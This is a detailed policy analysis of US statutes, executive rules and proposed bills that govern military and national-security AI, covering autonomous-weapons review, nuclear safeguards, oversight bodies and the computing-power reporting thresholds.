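The provisions differ a lot in how strongly they bind officials. A binding limit forbids something. A duty to create a policy requires officials to write rules but leaves most of the content to them. A reporting duty requires officials to tell Congress what they have done. A statement of policy announces a principle, with no deadline and no penalty for ignoring it.

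| Fiscal year and section | Force | What it covers | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, section 251 | Reporting duty | Changes to Directive 3000.09 | Within 30 days of a change |
| 2025, section 1066 | Reporting duty | Approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year through 2029 |
| 2025, statement on nuclear weapons | Statement of policy | AI and nuclear safeguards | None |
| 2026, section 1061 | Reporting duty | Waivers under Directive 3000.09 | Within 30 days of a waiver |
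| 2026, section 1513 | Duty to create a policy | Security of AI systems and the contractors that supply them | Progress update due 16 June 2026 |
| 2026, section 1533 | Duty to create a policy | Assessment of AI models | Method due 1 June 2027 |
| 2026, section 1535 | Duty to create a policy | Preparation for much more advanced AI | Report due 31 January 2027 |
| 2026, ban on some foreign AI | Binding limit | Products such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek | In force |

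The only binding limit in the table depends on who made the AI. It bars an officer from using DeepSeek's model even for routine work such as writing a press release. No provision in the table would stop an officer from using an American model to choose targets.

The fiscal 2026 act contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, and Basumallik and colleagues note that many are meant to speed up adoption. One of these, section 1534, created a task force to promote "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can try out AI tools without affecting real operations. Sandboxes can make the armed forces safer as well as faster, because a clerk who has seen a model produce a made-up fact in one is less likely to trust it blindly at work.

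### Reports on autonomous weapons

The three reporting duties on autonomous weapons build on each other. The fiscal 2024 act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about changes to the rules. The fiscal 2025 act adds a yearly report on how the Pentagon applies them, covering which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, including any that skipped senior review under a waiver. The fiscal 2026 act requires prompt notice of each waiver.

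The waiver notice must be written and unclassified, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex. It must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long the waiver will last. The Congressional Research Service notes that this requirement amends the U.S. Code, the permanent collection of federal law.

Suppose the Deputy Secretary waives senior review for a new attack drone on 1 March and expects the waiver to last six months. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees by the end of March, by which time troops could already have used the drone in combat. If the waiver is still in force two years later, the Pentagon doesn't have to send a new notice. Basumallik and colleagues point out that an old waiver might not appear in the yearly reports either, and they suggest requiring an update whenever a waiver lasts longer than estimated.

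None of the three duties lets the committees reject a weapon. If they object, they have to persuade the Pentagon, cut the programme's funding or pass another law. Without the duties, though, the committees would have no right to learn of a waiver. If the Pentagon has finished the overdue update of Directive 3000.09 without telling the public, the duties still require it to tell the committees what it changed and why.

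### Assessing and securing AI models

Section 1533 is the closest these acts come to a general safety rule for military AI. It creates a team, led by the head of CDAO, that must write a standard method for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. The method must include standards for performance, testing procedures, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also write guidelines for judging models the Pentagon is considering buying, and decide how closely to examine each model based on the risk of its final use.

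Congress didn't set a minimum score or say what happens to a model that does badly. Basumallik and colleagues think this is partly sensible, because a technical threshold written into law could soon be out of date and hard to change. They are more critical of the act's undefined terms, such as "governance structures".

The timetable is a bigger problem. The team has until June 2027 to finish the method and until January 2028 to assess the major systems already in use. But Defense Secretary Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon could therefore deploy a model released on 1 January 2027 by the end of that month, four months before the method is due and eleven months before the assessment deadline. By the assessment deadline, it might have replaced the model several times.

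The deadline for assessments covers only "major" systems, meaning those with at least 500 users a year in the department, and excludes systems used purely for research or testing. GenAI.mil qualifies because it has a million users, but a targeting tool used by 40 analysts at one headquarters does not, even though its mistakes could be far worse. The act doesn't make clear whether the team's method applies to these smaller systems. A threshold based on risk as well as number of users would have been better.

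Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to work with industry and universities on a security framework to guard against threats such as insiders, tampering and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. The Pentagon must then amend its purchasing regulations, or take similar action, so that contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI must follow the framework's practices.

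This section comes closer to a development rule than the others, because it could govern how a company protects a model before any soldier uses it. Like other contract terms, it doesn't bind a company that does no defence business. Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Given Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is the greater risk, Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to favour speed unless Congress keeps asking about it.

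### The committee on future AI

Section 1535 requires an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to prepare the Pentagon for much more capable systems, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across nearly all intellectual work. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and most of its other members are senior officials from the armed services and the Pentagon's technology offices.

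By 31 January 2027 the committee must send Congress a report that includes:

- a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI and reducing its risks
- a forecast of how the technology will develop
- an analysis of how it could affect military operations, training and budgets
- a strategy with ethical and technical guardrails to keep people making the appropriate decisions
- an assessment of rivals' progress and the threats it creates.

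This list is demanding for a body that only has to meet quarterly and has no staff or budget of its own. The Pentagon had to establish it by 1 April 2026, so it might meet only three or four times before the report is due. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that it existed, although the act doesn't require an announcement. They worry that its busy members will hand the work to junior staff, who may be able to write a report but not settle disagreements between departments.

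Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to Hegseth in March to ask for a briefing on the committee. Such interest from Congress may matter more than the text of the law, particularly after January 2027. The committee continues until 31 December 2027, but the law requires no further reports in those last eleven months, when the committee could be putting its policy into practice.

### Example: AI and nuclear weapons

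The rule on nuclear weapons shows how legal force and coverage can move in opposite directions. It has gone through three versions since 2024.

The 2024 Framework banned removing the human from critical steps in decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons, including some of the work done before the president decides. The ban lapsed with NSM-25 in June 2026.

In the fiscal 2025 act, which became law two months after the Framework came out, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The declaration mentions the functioning of the weapons, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It survived the events of June 2026, but it is only a statement of what "should" not happen and carries no reporting duty or penalty.

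The third version, in the Senate's fiscal 2027 bill, would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association. Members of both parties sought a similar ban in 2023. The Senate's ban would be binding, but it would cover a narrower range of actions than the Framework did.

The table shows how each version would apply to hypothetical software that combines satellite and radar data, warns the president of incoming missiles and recommends a response.

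| | 2024 Framework | Fiscal 2025 act | Senate's fiscal 2027 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Rescinded | In force | Proposed |
| Force | Ban, in an executive rule | Statement of policy | Ban, in a statute |
| Software warns the president with no analyst checking | Forbidden if the check is a critical step | Not expressly addressed | Allowed |
| Software recommends targets | A human must stay in the critical steps | Not expressly addressed | Allowed |
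| Software orders the launch by itself | Forbidden | Contrary to US policy | Forbidden |
| Software cancels an attack by itself | Forbidden if critical to the president's decision | Not expressly addressed | Apparently allowed |

The Senate text would rule out a machine starting a nuclear war without a human decision. It would do much less if a president had ten minutes to decide and only a false alarm from software to go on, because a human would still make the decision, even though the software would largely determine it.

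Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill on 2 June that would ban the use of AI for nuclear targeting, but the committee did not include that ban. A reasonable argument for leaving it out is that a broad ban might cover ordinary software that helps planners compare routes or estimate damage. A rule closer to the Framework's would allow such software but require a person to check it.

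### The Senate's proposed rules for autonomous weapons

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the fiscal 2027 act on 10 June and approved it by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The committee's version would give military AI its first detailed statutory rules. The rules largely follow a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced two days earlier, and the committee's Republican majority accepted the rules into its draft.

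The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the same bill would create a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The committee keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds a second standard, that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.

Those phrases would be little help by themselves, but the committee also lists what a system must have. According to the Arms Control Association, the system must:

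- let human operators supervise it and give them enough data to do so
- include a way to intervene or stop it
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The requirement to be able to stop a weapon could change some designs. Directive 3000.09 lets the tank-hunting munition described earlier work without anyone watching, but the Senate text would also require a way for someone to intervene. Nobody can intervene if the enemy jams the munition's radio link, so the Army might have to make it abandon the attack whenever it loses contact. That would be safer for any farmer in the area, but it would defeat much of the purpose of a weapon meant to work through jamming. The effect on designs will depend largely on whether the final wording requires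 a means of stopping the weapon at every moment or only under normal conditions.

Recording the logic of an attack is easy for some systems and hard for others. An air-defence system that follows fixed rules can store the speed and heading that triggered it. A neural network can store the input image and a confidence score, but not a readable chain of reasons. A language model's explanation for ranking one building above another may not match what produced the ranking. Even so, the image, score and time would give investigators much more to work with after a mistaken strike.

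The bill would also write the directive's review process into law, so a Secretary could no longer abolish the review by signing a new directive. The Senate Armed Services Committee says this part of the bill covers standards for human judgment, testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central store of incident reports. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to make sure weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

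The incident store would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are useful because they happen more often than disasters. If three units each see a drone briefly lock on to an ambulance, each may think it was a one-off, but someone who reads all three reports will probably see a fault in the software.

Basumallik and colleagues found that the Senate text doesn't mention the directive's existing waiver for urgent military need, which leaves open whether the waiver would survive. The Pentagon could argue that it would because Congress didn't abolish it, and critics could reply that an official can't waive a statute without permission from Congress. The committee could prevent this dispute by adding a sentence or two to the text.

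### The House bill and rival proposals

The House committee's version would also require a new policy on autonomous weapons but would leave much more of it to the Pentagon. The department would have a year to update Directive 3000.09. The updated directive would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force.

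Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, prefers the Senate's approach. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* faults the House draft for failing to strengthen human oversight and control. The criticism is fair as a comparison, since knowing whom to blame for a bad strike is different from being able to stop it. But the House text would still achieve something, because it would legally require the Pentagon to keep a policy on autonomous weapons.

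The proposals also differ on domestic surveillance. The Senate text would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Domestic surveillance was one of the two issues on which Anthropic refused to compromise. Rocco adds that the bill recognises the need to assess privacy risks. Neither Rocco nor Basumallik and colleagues mention a surveillance ban in the House version.

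The Arms Control Association judged the Senate wording less specific than that of other Democratic proposals. Vague wording in this area tends to favour the agency. If the Pentagon bought the location records of a million phones, without names, and had AI look for unusual patterns, its lawyers might say that it was studying patterns and not profiling individuals. A ban that explicitly covered purchased data could settle that. But too broad a ban could stop a base from using AI to spot an intruder at its fence.

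Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly each introduced a bill. Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* was the most influential, because the committee adopted substantial parts of it. Kelly introduced the bill on 4 June, with a companion effort by Representative Suhas Subramanyam. It keeps Directive 3000.09's definition of an autonomous weapon almost word for word.

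Schiff's bill, the *HALO Act* (2026), would reach further back in the process, covering autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets". It would apply from design onwards, and the Secretary would have 90 days to issue rules on the chain of command for each system. The bill is still limited to weapon systems, so its requirements would apply to the earlier example's target-ranking model if the Pentagon treated the model as part of a weapon, even though an officer makes the final choice. They probably would not apply if the Pentagon treated it as an ordinary headquarters tool.

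In the House, Don Beyer and three colleagues introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* on 16 July. It covers "artificial intelligence-enabled systems" as well as autonomous weapons, so it might apply more easily to a headquarters tool. It would require "appropriate levels of human command responsibility", which is as open to interpretation as the directive's wording.

### Where the fiscal 2027 act stands

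The AI provisions are in a bill that is stalled for other reasons. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 in favor of advancing it, short of the 60 votes needed (DeCamp 2026, *Senate Democrats Block Advancement of $1.1 Trillion NDAA Over Iran War*). Democrats blocked the bill to protest the war with Iran, even though they had written most of its AI section.

The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that House leaders had arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules. Senate Republican leaders had already said they lacked the votes for it. The next day the Senate withdrew the motion to take up its own bill, according to the tracking service BillTrack50 (2026).

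The bill was still unfinished on 12 November, when Democrats were trying to remove a section on developing weapons technology with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). The Pentagon's 30 November memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command still included plans in case no legislation passed. By early December, no agreement between the two chambers on a text had been publicly reported.

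This delay is not unusual, because each of the last three acts also became law in December. But if the bill isn't law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and the next Congress would have to start again with a new bill.

Negotiators could also drop or rewrite any of the AI provisions before a final vote. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the bill could include another attempt to override state AI laws, like the one Congress removed from last year's act shortly before passing it. If the override became law, an act meant to strengthen the rules for military AI could weaken those for civilian AI.

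### What would survive without the executive rules?

If the president and the Secretary withdrew every executive policy on AI, including NSPM-11, Directive 3000.09, the five ethical principles and OMB's memos, the ban on DeepSeek and similar products would remain, along with the statement about nuclear safeguards. So would the duties to write a security framework, assess major AI models and report on advanced AI. Two older statutes would still require OMB to issue guidance for civilian agencies.

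General law would remain as well. The armed forces would still have to follow the law of war, and surveillance statutes and the Constitution would protect people in the United States. Another older law requires realistic operational tests before a major weapons programme goes into full production. That requirement would cover a new bomber, but probably not a cheap drone or a software update.

The senior review of autonomous weapons, the special testing rules for them, and the requirement for appropriate human judgment would all disappear. The three acts would not forbid the Pentagon from fielding a weapon that picks its own human targets, as long as its use complied with the law of war.

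Some of the surviving provisions would also lose much of their effect, because they depend on the withdrawn policies. The Pentagon would presumably notify Congress under section 251 that it had cancelled Directive 3000.09, but the waiver notices would then stop because there would be no senior review to waive. The yearly report would still have to cover the deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but there might be no approvals to include. The team assessing AI models would have to check compliance with ethical principles that the Pentagon no longer had.

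Congress would therefore learn quickly if the main weapons policy were withdrawn, but it has put few protections into law that would remain in place. To bring any of the policy back, it would have to pass a law, over a veto if the president objected.

The Senate's fiscal 2027 text would change this more than the three earlier acts combined. If it became law, the review process, the means of stopping a weapon, the targeting records and the nuclear launch ban would all stay in place even if the directive were withdrawn. It would not cover the CIA, and most of the 2024 Framework's safeguards for intelligence work would still have no basis in statute.

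## Who checks compliance, and what can outsiders see?

The laws Congress has passed on military AI mostly require reports, which help only if someone checks them and can act on what they find. Several bodies inside and outside the agencies have a role in this, but while most can ask questions and publish criticism, they can't order a system switched off.

| Checker | What it can demand | Can it stop a system? |
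|---|---|---|
| Programme offices and commanders | Any test or record within their own project or command | Yes, at once |
| The Pentagon's operational testing office | Test plans and results for the programmes it oversees | No, but its report normally has to come before a major weapon's full production |
| Inspectors general | Documents and interviews within their own department | No, they recommend |
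| Privacy and civil liberties officers | Information from their own agency | No, they advise its head |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Records of counterterrorism programmes, including classified ones | No, it recommends |
| Congressional committees | Reports, briefings, testimony and documents | Only if Congress passes a law or cuts the funding |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Agency records and interviews | No, it recommends |
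| Courts | Evidence from the two sides in a lawsuit | Yes, if someone entitled to sue does so and wins |

### Checks inside the agencies

The people who build or use a system see its faults first. A programme manager reads the test results before anyone else, and a commander can ground a drone within minutes. But they also have deadlines. The leaders of the Pentagon's seven priority AI projects must report their progress every month, so a manager who learns that a targeting tool confuses buses with missile launchers may have to choose between fixing it and meeting a deadline promised to the Under Secretary.

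Privacy and civil liberties officers are slightly more independent of the project. A statute requires the Pentagon, the CIA and several other agencies to have them, so they remained in place after the 2024 Framework ended. They lost the extra AI duties the Framework had given them, except where an agency's own policy preserves those duties. They can still take complaints and advise the head of the agency, who can ignore the advice.

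Inspectors general have more independence because they report to Congress as well as to the head of their department. In January 2025, President Trump removed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the removals were unlawful but did not reinstate the officials who had sued. The Pentagon's office still operates under new leadership, but whoever runs it knows that the last inspector general was removed. The Defense Secretary can also block an audit that touches on operational plans or intelligence if national security requires it, although the inspector general must then tell Congress.

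### The operational testing office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation leads the Pentagon office that checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed tests, according to a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The director reports to the Secretary and Congress.

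On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian posts. In the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he argued that the office had taken on redundant work that no law required, and that this slowed the delivery of weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former defence officials said the cuts could speed up fielding, at the risk of losing independent oversight.

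Adding up the figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the Pentagon testing office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by the following January. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) puts the starting size at 82 civilians, and Senator Warren's letter gives 126 authorised positions. Depending on the starting count, the first cut removed between 63% and 76% of the civilian posts.

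The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because of the reorganisation. If the list was still at 173 in January 2026, the office had nearly four programmes per civilian post, up from three before the cuts. This ratio understates the problem, because staff can't easily replace the expertise of colleagues who left. Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes in fields they did not know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

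Congress had mostly protected the office's money. According to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the testing budget was $348.7 million in fiscal 2025 and $336.1 million in fiscal 2026. In December 2025 Congress also required the Secretary to request enough each year for the office to carry out its legal duties. The fiscal 2027 request, published four months later, was $112.4 million, a cut of two-thirds from fiscal 2026. Congress doesn't have to accept the cut, and the Senate's draft defence act would give the office more work on autonomous weapons.

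The office also misses many projects. The Pentagon runs about 110 efforts through the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for prototypes and quick purchases, and only 15 of them were on the oversight list in February 2026, according to the Office of Senator Warren. Testing staff worry that the armed services could use this route to avoid operational tests. AI and drone projects are obvious candidates for the route because their developers want to field something quickly and improve it later.

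Albon (2025) reports in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* that, according to unnamed sources, the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a proposed national missile shield, had helped to trigger the cuts. Anonymous accounts of motive deserve some caution. Whatever Hegseth's reasons were, one memo was enough to remove most of the civilian posts in an office that Congress had made independent by statute.

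### The oversight board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is an agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effects on people's rights. Its members can read classified records. The board has five seats and needs three members to do business. Since President Trump removed its three Democrats in early 2025, it has had only one member, the Republican Beth Williams.

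Two of the three fired members sued. A judge ruled in May 2025 that the firings were illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025), but the D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). Their case became harder a year later. The Supreme Court voted 6–3 to strike down limits on the president's power to remove Federal Trade Commission commissioners and overruled a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

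On 13 November 2026, James was still urging the appeals court to protect the board's independence (James 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*). By early December, no decision had been publicly reported.

Travis LeBlanc, one of the members who sued, told Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* that without a quorum the board cannot issue reports or guidance. Williams can make statements only in her own name. The staff still publish reports under a policy the full board adopted in October 2024, but their authority is disputed. In an April 2026 report, they praised Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. An American Civil Liberties Union lawyer dismissed the report as the product of "a single member hostile to civil liberties concerns", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog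 backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

That criticism doesn't fit all the staff's work. In another report, they found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and did little to guide how the bureau uses its resources. None of the recent work listed on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page is about AI. Even a full board would not oversee most military AI, because its remit is limited to counterterrorism.

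### Congress and its auditors

GAO has produced much of the public evidence on how the Pentagon follows its own rules, including evidence of the shortage of staff for responsible AI and the decline of the testing office. It has a legal right to agency records, and it works for Congress, so a Secretary cannot reorganise it. But agencies can ignore its recommendations. In December 2025 GAO made 13 on the Pentagon's testing policies, and by 12 August 2026 the department had addressed none of them, according to Senator Warren's letter.

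Committees have stronger powers, including subpoenas and control of the budget, but they can usually use them only when the majority wants to. Members of the minority can write letters, as Warren and Representative Donald Norcross did when they sent Hegseth 26 questions about the testing office and asked for answers within two weeks. One question was how the department chooses which programmes to drop from oversight, which shows how little even members of the defence committees had been able to find out.

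### Why an injured person usually cannot sue over the rules

The clause in NSPM-11 that gives nobody a right to sue is standard in presidential memoranda. The usual wording excludes both "substantive" rights, which are rights to an outcome, such as not having software profile you for your religion, and "procedural" rights, which are rights to a step, such as having the agency test the software first. NSM-25 had the same kind of clause, so nobody lost a right to sue when President Trump rescinded that memorandum.

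Suppose the threat-flagging software from the earlier example wrongly flags an engineer on her way home. Officers hold her for six hours, and a defence contractor that learns of the flag withdraws a job offer. She later discovers that the agency never tested the software. NSPM-11 requires rigorous testing, but she can't sue the agency for breaking that rule. She needs another legal basis, such as the Constitution or the Privacy Act, though agencies can exempt many of their intelligence and law enforcement records from parts of that act.

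The engineer also needs standing, which means showing that the defendant caused her a concrete injury that a court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had labelled 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court found that 1,853 of them had standing to seek damages over the label, because the bureau had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 did not, because the label had stayed in the bureau's files. The engineer would probably have standing, since officers detained her and she lost a job, but a traveller whose false flag sits unused in a database probably would not.

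Secrecy makes standing harder to prove. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing because they could not show that the government was about to intercept their messages, and only the government knew whether it was. If a case goes ahead, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence, and a judge may have to dismiss the case if it can't continue without that evidence.

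People who sue sometimes win. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, was on the no-fly list because an FBI agent had ticked the wrong boxes on a form in 2004. She sued in 2006, and in 2014 a judge ordered the government to correct its records. The mistake was on a single form, and the agent who made it could testify. To challenge a model's score, she would have needed to know which version of the model produced it and from what data, and her lawyers could not have cross-examined the model. Foreigners injured by a strike abroad have even less chance of winning, because American courts rarely review military targeting.

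### What the public can learn

The Pentagon has published the rules for reviewing autonomous weapons but almost nothing about the reviews. In March 2019, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed a senior review under Directive 3000.09. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* describes months of questions, after the directive's 2023 revision, about whether the department had approved any such weapons. Officials replied that they could not comment on any particular system. In August 2023, a department expert confirmed that the process had started but said details were "not unclassified".

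Some of this can reasonably be kept secret, because an enemy who knows how a particular munition selects its own targets can build decoys for it. A yearly count of reviews, approvals and refusals would reveal much less. The 2019 answer, zero, was a count of this kind.

Waivers of senior review are slightly easier to trace because the notices to Congress are unclassified. But the Pentagon doesn't have to publish them, so the public depends on a committee or one of its members to release them. For other AI in national security systems, the duty to publish yearly totals of waivers ended when the 2024 Framework did. The Framework never required a public list of high-impact uses. Outsiders can't tell from GAO's figure of 378 Pentagon AI uses which ones could get someone killed.

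The public can now see less about testing too. By 31 July 2026 the testing office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that the Pentagon defends its cuts to the office as saving money. Savings can't explain the removal of old reports, which cost almost nothing to keep online. The law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report, and Warren and Norcross argue that Congress always meant the public to have one too.

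### Do insiders make better checkers?

Defenders of internal oversight argue that insiders have security clearances, knowledge of military operations, and the authority to give orders, all of which an outside regulator would lack. The authority to give orders is the hardest to replace. If a drone starts following an ambulance, its commander can recall it before a regulator could obtain the video.

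Surveillance under Section 702 is a useful test of this argument, although it does not concern AI specifically. It picks up some Americans' messages, which FBI staff can search for under certain rules. The bureau has admitted to improper searches, including for people involved in the January 2021 Capitol riot and people arrested during racial justice protests in 2020. These searches happened even though the bureau had cleared staff, expertise and the power to discipline its own employees.

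According to Nextgov, PCLOB played a major role in exposing violations of the rules because its members could read the classified records. Congress then tightened the rules in 2024, when the law was due to expire unless Congress renewed it. FBI searches for Americans' information fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

The fall doesn't prove that the remaining searches are proper, and the board's staff have warned that agents who hesitate to search may miss real threats. But the reviewers needed clearance to find the violations and didn't need to work for the FBI, two conditions that defenders of internal oversight tend to treat as one. They were probably more willing to report what they found because they didn't work there. Congress also had leverage that it lacks over most military AI, since no comparable expiry date forces the Pentagon to ask for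 permission again.

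## Why do the rules govern use rather than development or computing power?

Most rules for military and intelligence AI cover how an agency uses a system, so the people who check these systems mostly ask about use. Few rules concern how anyone trains a model, and neither NSM-25 nor NSPM-11 limits the computing power used to train one. A 2023 executive order did make computing power the trigger for a rule, but the order applied mainly to private developers and lasted less than fifteen months.

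### What the texts cover

The 2024 Framework applied to AI "when it is being used as a component" of a national security system. It also covered AI that agencies developed or bought for such systems. But agencies had to complete the main safeguards only before using high-impact AI, so an agency could train a model for two years before having to write a risk assessment.

A footnote in the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* exempted six activities altogether:

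- writing rules or policy for AI outside the agencies
- evaluating a company's AI product when the company might face enforcement or national security action
- developing general standards and methods for testing AI
- basic and applied research, unless its purpose was to develop a particular application within the agency
- evaluating a product that the agency did not already use, solely to decide whether to buy it
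- using AI in controlled conditions to carry out the tests that the Framework required.

The last exemption was unavoidable, since an agency would otherwise have had to test a system before it was allowed to test it. The research exemption left a bigger gap. The safeguards did not apply when a laboratory trained a model to study how well AI can find flaws in software, even though the model could be just as dangerous as if the laboratory had trained it as a tool for its own analysts. The safeguards did cover a tool of that kind, but the laboratory did not have to meet them until the analysts were about to start using it.

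Directive 3000.09 does cover development, but only of weapons, and some autonomous weapons need senior approval before development formally begins. If the Army builds a commercial language model into a drone, the directive applies to the drone project, including how the model performs in the drone, but not to the company's earlier training of the model.

NSPM-11 has a few provisions on development. For example, agencies may not develop AI to censor free speech, and the AI they adopt must be "designed to be" reliable and controllable. These provisions concern a system's purpose or the quality of the finished product. None depends on the size of a training run or requires agencies to report training runs.

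NSPM-11 treats computing power as something the government needs more of. The White House ordered a roadmap, due on 3 September 2026, for giving every national security agency adequate access to advanced computing. The roadmap should include new high-security facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale" and a test range for national security uses of AI, if Congress provides the money.

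The Biden administration took much the same view. In NSM-25, the White House told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned computing facilities. It also gave the Energy Department 180 days to start a pilot project on the computing and data needed for tasks including "frontier AI-scale training".

### The 2023 reporting threshold

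By contrast, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (30 October 2023), directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models." These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control.

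Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

A company above the threshold had to report:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from interference
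- who held the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous flaws or abilities.

Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and capacity. The order did not forbid any training run or require permission for one.

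The federal rule that counted computing power was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for making sure American industry can support national defence. Under 50 U.S.C. 4555(a), the president can obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" for that purpose, including for studies of what industry can do. The rule was therefore a defence measure too, but it was aimed at companies. The Commerce Department reasoned that manufacturers would build the models it covered into military equipment, so the government needed to know which models existed, how reliable they were and whether enemies could misuse them.

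Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and published a proposed reporting rule that September. Developers would have reported every three months on their plans for the next six months, then answered follow-up questions within 30 days. The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the country, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. The proposal did not mention federal agencies. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

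President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which contained the revocation, also gave the national security adviser 45 days to recommend which Biden-era national security memoranda to rescind. NSM-25 was among those under review, yet it and its rules on use outlasted the threshold by more than sixteen months.

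### Working out a training run

A common estimate of the operations in a training run is 6 times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each parameter, the model needs about two operations to process a token (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to learn from it. Commerce's proposed rule likewise counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

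Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

This is 20% over the threshold. A cluster with a theoretical top speed of exactly 10^20 operations per second would need 1.2 million seconds, or about 14 days, at that speed, and about 35 days at a more realistic 40% of it. If the company used 30 trillion tokens instead, the total would be 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, although the model might be almost as capable.

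The next table adds a much smaller model and covers adapting both for targeting by training them further on a billion tokens of military reports.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large general model | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Small general model | 10 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | No |
| Adapting the large model for targeting | 500 billion | 1 billion | 3 × 10^21 | No |
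| Adapting the small model for targeting | 10 billion | 1 billion | 6 × 10^19 | No |

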